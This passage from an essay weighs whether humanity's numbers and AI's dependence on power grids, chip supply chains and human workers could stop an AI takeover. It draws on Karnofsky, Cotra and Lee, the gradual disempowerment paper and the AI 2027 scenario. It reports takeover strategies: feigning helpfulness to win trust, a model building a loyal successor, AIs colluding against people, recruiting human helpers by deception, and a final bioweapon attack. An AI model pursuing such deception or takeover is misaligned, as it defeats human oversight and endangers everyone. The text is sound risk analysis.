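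The two groups of cases differ partly in how concentrated authority was. The Aztec and Inca empires had capitals, emperors and systems of tribute that the Spanish could seize and use. The Mapuche of southern Chile had no emperor to capture, and held off the Spanish for most of three centuries. Holding Kabul likewise gave foreign armies little control over the Afghan countryside. People today live all over the planet, but they depend on a fairly small number of governments, banks, power grids and communication networks, so by this measure most of them are in a weaker position than their geographic spread suggests.

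The armies in Vietnam and Afghanistan could also go home. Their governments had limited aims and had to answer for the lives and money lost, and each eventually decided that the war was not worth continuing. The resistance also had help from abroad. The Soviet Union and China supplied North Vietnam, the United States armed the Afghans who fought the Soviets, and the Taliban could retreat into Pakistan. AIs trying to take over the world would have no home to withdraw to and no voters to tire of the war. Humanity would have no foreign ally, unless some of the AIs took its side.

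Other differences favour people. The Aztecs could not attack Spain, whereas human armies can reach the data centres that AIs run on. Cortés had a few soldiers of his own, while AIs without bodies would depend even more than he did on finding people willing to fight for them. Guerrillas are good at cutting cables and power lines, which AIs would need more than any occupying army has. An AI might not need to control the mountains of Afghanistan, but it would have to protect every line that carried its electricity.

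## Physical dependence, human allies and gradual loss of control

AIs depend on power lines and on the people who run the power stations, mine the metals and make replacement chips. The eight billion objection is strongest when it rests on this dependence, because AIs cannot destroy the people who keep them running and would be reckless to start an open war with them.

Yudkowsky compared losing a conflict with a powerful AI to everyone on Earth falling dead in the same second. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, replies that if this happened today, the AI would soon stop running too. Its processors last about five to seven years, and replacing them takes one of the most complicated supply chains in existence. Only a few companies can do each step, and much of the necessary knowledge is in their engineers' heads. An AI could try to learn all this work, but it couldn't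 be confident of success without practice. People would find it much easier to notice an AI practising chip manufacture than an AI lying about its goals.

A reader complained that the article made no effort to think creatively from the AI's side and so overlooked obvious partial solutions. The reader still agreed that an AI would need people for some time, and thought the interesting question was how long.

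### How long AIs will need people

Factories had about 5 million industrial robots in 2025, 9 percent more than a year earlier, according to the International Federation of Robotics (2026), the industry's trade body. The global average is 152 robots per 10,000 employees, or one for every 66 employees. Even Singapore, with 873 per 10,000, has more than eleven employees per robot.

Humanoid robots could in principle do jobs designed for human bodies, but there are few of them. The research firm Counterpoint counted more than 38,000 shipped worldwide in the first three quarters of 2026, according to Eastmoney's *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026). Tao and Zhang (2026) report a much higher Chinese industry estimate in *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units*, of more than 40,000 from China alone in the first half of the year. The two counts probably use different definitions of a humanoid.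 Most of these robots do little that an AI would need. Yang (2026) reports in *Counterpoint：2026 年上半年全球人形机器人出货量同比增长近 300%，商用落地持续提速* that more than 60 percent of those Counterpoint counted in the first half went to entertainment, research, education and data collection. Manufacturing and logistics took 18 percent, or about 4,000 machines.

In January 2026 Cotra, whose earlier report supplied the figures for Karnofsky's calculation, proposed a milestone called self-sufficient AI. This is a population of AIs, together with its chips, factories and robots, that could keep copying itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. She thinks it might exist within five years and more likely than not will exist within ten. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has written about robots and self-driving cars for years, thinks there is a less than 10 percent chance of it happening within twenty years. His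 median estimate is fifty years, and he gives a 10 to 20 percent chance that it never happens.

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Lee disagree mainly about whether robots lack good minds or good bodies. Cotra thinks the minds are the bigger problem, and AI companies are improving those quickly. Lee thinks the bodies are also far from adequate. Human hands have fine control and a great many touch sensors, and a human body can work for decades, while a robot that has to go back to the factory every week with a worn elbow motor is useless. He recalls small delivery robots on a university campus that worked well and seemed about to spread everywhere. Six years later, the company had grown a lot, but the robots were still not everywhere. Once a humanoid with all the necessary abilities exists, he expects it to take another ten to twenty years before there are 100 million or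 a billion cheap and reliable ones.

Recent growth gives Cotra some support. Counterpoint's figure for the first half of 2026 was nearly four times that for the first half of 2025. If yearly shipments kept quadrupling from about 50,000, they would pass 100 million in six years. But growth from such a small base rarely lasts that long, and growth alone would not fix the elbow motors.

Lee and Cotra also disagree about unwritten knowledge. Lee suspects that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Cotra replies that companies will train AIs to do those jobs because it is profitable, and that smarter AIs will get better at working things out by trial and error. Her argument is more convincing for chip factories, where demand is enormous, than for their thousands of obscure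 suppliers.

Cotra guesses that keeping today's AIs running takes tens of millions of people. That is about 1 percent of humanity or less, so most of the eight billion have no direct leverage over AI. The figure may be too low, because those workers need food, housing and transport. Clara Collier, who interviewed Cotra, doubted that anyone could cleanly separate chips and energy from the rest of the economy. Cotra wants researchers to track the number as it falls. If it reached a few thousand, a small group of willing or coerced helpers would be enough to keep the AIs running.

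An AI's dependence on people protects them from extinction much better than from disempowerment. An AI that needs workers has a reason to keep them alive, but it could still control them, as rulers have always controlled people they needed. Cotra thinks AIs could plausibly take over and stay in control while people still did key physical tasks. Lee can imagine a society in which an AI makes the important decisions and people wearing cameras and earpieces carry them out, and he thinks this would be possible a decade or more before robots could replace those people. He hopes nobody would put up with it. The workers would have power over the AI, but only if enough of them refused to work at the same time.

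### The off switch

Cutting the power is the most direct way for people to use their control of the hardware, because it would stop a data centre as soon as its backup generators ran out of fuel. Refusing to make new chips would take years to weaken an AI.

In his Cold Takes essay, Karnofsky agrees that the ability to unplug servers would make a takeover harder, but he doesn't find it very comforting. AIs without bodies could still act through people who worked for them and machines they operated remotely. He also expects companies to put huge numbers of AIs to work across the economy because it is profitable. People could come to depend on AIs long before AIs stop needing people, which may take decades. If AIs came to manage food deliveries, payments and the electricity grid, shutting them all down would cut off those services too. A government that could easily switch off one faulty system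 would hesitate to switch off every system in the country on a suspicion.

People would also have to recognise when they needed to resist. In his July 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, Karnofsky suggested that the best strategy for an AI that wanted power might be to do nothing except be as helpful, honest and harmless as possible. People would then put it "in charge of more and more stuff" of their own accord. Researchers might find hints of deception inside the model, but they would struggle to convince anyone without bad behaviour to point to.

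This strategy would require millions of copies to behave well for years, and a single careless one could expose the rest. Karnofsky, writing in 2022, expected some warning signs. But he pointed out that civil wars and revolutions have them too, and that people still go from peace to fighting very quickly once they see a chance of winning.

### Would people fight on one side?

AIs that lack bodies need human helpers, as the Spanish and British conquerors did, and could recruit them through deception, payment or sincere agreement. All three have worked for humans. In early 2024 fraudsters used AI-generated video of colleagues to trick an employee of the engineering firm Arup into sending them about $25 million. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, sold secrets to Moscow for more than $2 million. Kim Philby, a senior British intelligence officer, spied for the Soviet Union because he believed in its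 cause.

Some people might also side with AIs out of conviction. Karnofsky often hears the objection that an AI victory might be fine, or even good, because AIs could deserve rights. He answers that AIs may well deserve them, but that a world run entirely on AIs' goals might contain nothing that people value. Another reader of the AI Impacts article suggested that the prospect of AIs replacing us "hurts less" if we think of them as our descendants.

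It is less clear how much AIs could add to ordinary fraud and bribery. In 2025, Karnofsky counted persuasion among the overrated AI risks. Yet his list of worthwhile safety projects included tracking intense bonds between people and AIs, and perhaps discouraging them, because such bonds could help a takeover. These views are compatible if people seldom act on a stranger's clever argument but often follow advice from a companion they have trusted for years.

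Recruiting a few spies is also much easier than winning over everyone whose work an AI needs. AI Impacts makes this point about the engineers in the chip supply chain, who live in many countries and hold many different opinions. But an AI wouldn't have to win most of them over, because they already do the work for wages. A technician at a power station doesn't usually ask what each customer does with the electricity. The tens of millions of people who keep AI running could go on doing so throughout a takeover just by going to work, unless someone convinced them it was happening.

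### Losing control without a fight

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how humanity could lose control without any AI rebelling. It argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well now because people deliberately steer them, for instance by voting and choosing what to buy, and because these systems cannot work without human labour and thought. That dependence gives those in charge a reason to keep people educated, healthy and reasonably content. Its effect is easy to underestimate because nobody has ever seen a large society without it.

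Workers have received about 60 percent of American GDP for more than a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent. People earn money by working and spend it on things they want, so companies make those things. If AIs can do the work better and more cheaply, a company that keeps its human staff will lose business to one that replaces them. As wages shrink, ordinary people's choices direct a smaller share of production. People might still live very well on investments or state payments, a condition that Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, AIs outbid people for land and energy until many people can't afford necessities.

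Governments need taxpayers, officials, soldiers and police. Rulers know that soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. A government that relied on taxes from AI companies and automated its police would have much less to fear from its citizens and less to gain by listening to them. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with states that rely on oil revenue, which are often less responsive to the public. Norway has remained a democracy after finding a great deal of oil, but it still needs its citizens to work and pay taxes.

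Culture depends on people in a similar way. Beliefs that ruined a community have tended to disappear with it. Once AIs write, recommend and discuss much of what people read, they could keep a harmful idea in circulation no matter how much damage it did.

Changes in one of these areas make the others worse. If wages collapse, the obvious remedy is for the state to pay everyone an income, but people would then depend on a state that no longer relies on their taxes. Companies that profit from replacing workers can also use some of the profit to lobby for laws that let them replace more. All of this could happen even if every AI did what its owner asked, so making each AI obedient would not be enough to prevent it.

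In this account, the size of the human population gives people influence because employers, armies and governments need so many of them. That influence would fade as those institutions needed fewer people, without any battle that eight billion humans could win.

It is harder to establish that the loss would be permanent. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that survivors are permanently disempowered only if they have lost every realistic way to regain influence, and that dependence on AI does not have to remove every such way. Strikes and revolts, two of the traditional ways, work largely by withholding labour and obedience. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to weaken both strikes and revolts, since employers could replace strikers and governments could predict unrest and stop it early.

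In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences criticises Kulveit and colleagues' account for leaving out organised opposition. He says they include only feedback that makes matters worse, and so describe a society that slides towards disaster without a serious fight. He expects people to react to what they think is coming, possibly long before it arrives, as depositors can bring down a healthy bank because they expect it to fail. Political movements might slow or reverse the adoption of AI, and countries might go in different directions.

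Jedlička gives good reasons to doubt that a gradual loss of control is likely, but weaker reasons to think it impossible. Kulveit and colleagues do ask why people wouldn't notice and stop it. They answer that pressure in each area spreads to the others, which is a better explanation of why resistance might fail than of why there would be so little of it. The outcome may depend mostly on timing, since people who organise while employers and armies still need them have far more bargaining power than people who wait.

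### Force as the last step

*AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), describes AIs that use force only after people have given them an industrial base. The AIs take over in one of its two endings, called "race". According to a note from November 2025, 2027 was the single most likely year for human-level AI in the forecasts behind the scenario, and the median dates were somewhat later.

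In the story, a fictional American company called OpenBrain finds evidence that its best model, Agent-4, is working against it. A Chinese competitor is only two months behind, so the committee overseeing the company votes 6 to 4 to keep using the model. Agent-4 then designs a successor, Agent-5, that is loyal to Agent-4. By the end of 2027, Agent-5 might be able to carry out a coup, but people could probably still shut it down. Instead of attempting a coup, it keeps giving excellent advice, and senior officials come to rely on it. Kokotajlo and colleagues deliberately give Agent-5 no magical power over minds, and they think the plot would still make sense if it were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist.

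In 2028 the AIs on each side warn their government about the other side's new weapons. Both countries set up special economic zones where AIs plan the factories and human workers build them, following instructions from phones and augmented-reality glasses. By the end of the year the zones are making a million robots a month. In mid-2030, when the AI no longer needs humans, it kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

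This order of events answers the objection from dependence, because the AI attacks only after people have helped it become self-sufficient. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* predicts a similar sequence in industry, in which AIs first direct human workers and later run fully autonomous robot factories.

The speed is much harder to believe. Counterpoint's figure of about 16,000 humanoids in the third quarter of 2026 is about 5,300 a month. Reaching a million a month by the end of 2028 would take roughly tenfold growth every year, compared with the recent fourfold. The scenario includes many kinds of robot, but factories installed only 600,000 industrial robots in 2025, or 50,000 a month. Kokotajlo and colleagues attribute the speed to superintelligent planning and to converting existing factories, as governments did in the Second World War. They also note that a modern car factory makes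 its own weight in cars in less than a year. If the build-up took twenty years, people would have far more chances to change course, though the AI would have no more reason to attack early.

### Would the AIs fight on one side?

In his 2022 argument, Karnofsky assumed the AIs would be united. One objection is that many companies and governments will have powerful AI, and this balance of power will stop any one of them from bringing down civilisation. Karnofsky called that a reasonable answer to many horror stories about new technology. But he argued that if the AIs all had different goals from people and were willing to cooperate, the balance that mattered would be between AIs as a whole and humans as a whole.

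The AIs might not cooperate with each other. AIs trained by similar methods could turn out to be more like each other than like people, which would help them cooperate. But if each wanted as much power as possible, even a small difference in their goals could break up an alliance. Karnofsky himself pointed to this obstacle in his July 2025 interview. According to the interview's published summary, he also thought that several responsible companies could use their AIs to detect and counter rogue ones, and that the side with 90 percent of the resources has usually won. This is close to the balance-of-power argument he had played down three years earlier.

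In *AI 2027*, an older model, Agent-3, helps people expose a newer one, Agent-4. Later, the American and Chinese AIs, which have different goals, make a deal at humanity's expense. They jointly design a successor that serves them both, and each government, believing the deal protects people, lets the successor replace its old model. Kokotajlo and colleagues acknowledge that such a successor can't be designed today, because nobody knows how to make a superintelligence reliably follow a set of goals. Until that problem is solved, rival AIs would have as much reason as people to distrust any superintelligence they built.

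People would also have a strong reason to unite, because an AI takeover would be bad for almost everyone, whereas in most civil wars each side has something to gain from victory. Karnofsky's comparison with revolutions may therefore underestimate how quickly people would join forces once they saw the danger. But getting them to see it would be difficult. In the race ending, China offers major concessions in return for a pause and most Americans favour talks, but the president refuses because the United States is winning.

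Karnofsky says that many AI developers don't believe in the risks and would be delighted if Anthropic dropped out of the race. He rejects the common view that all the developers would like to slow down but can't agree to do it together.
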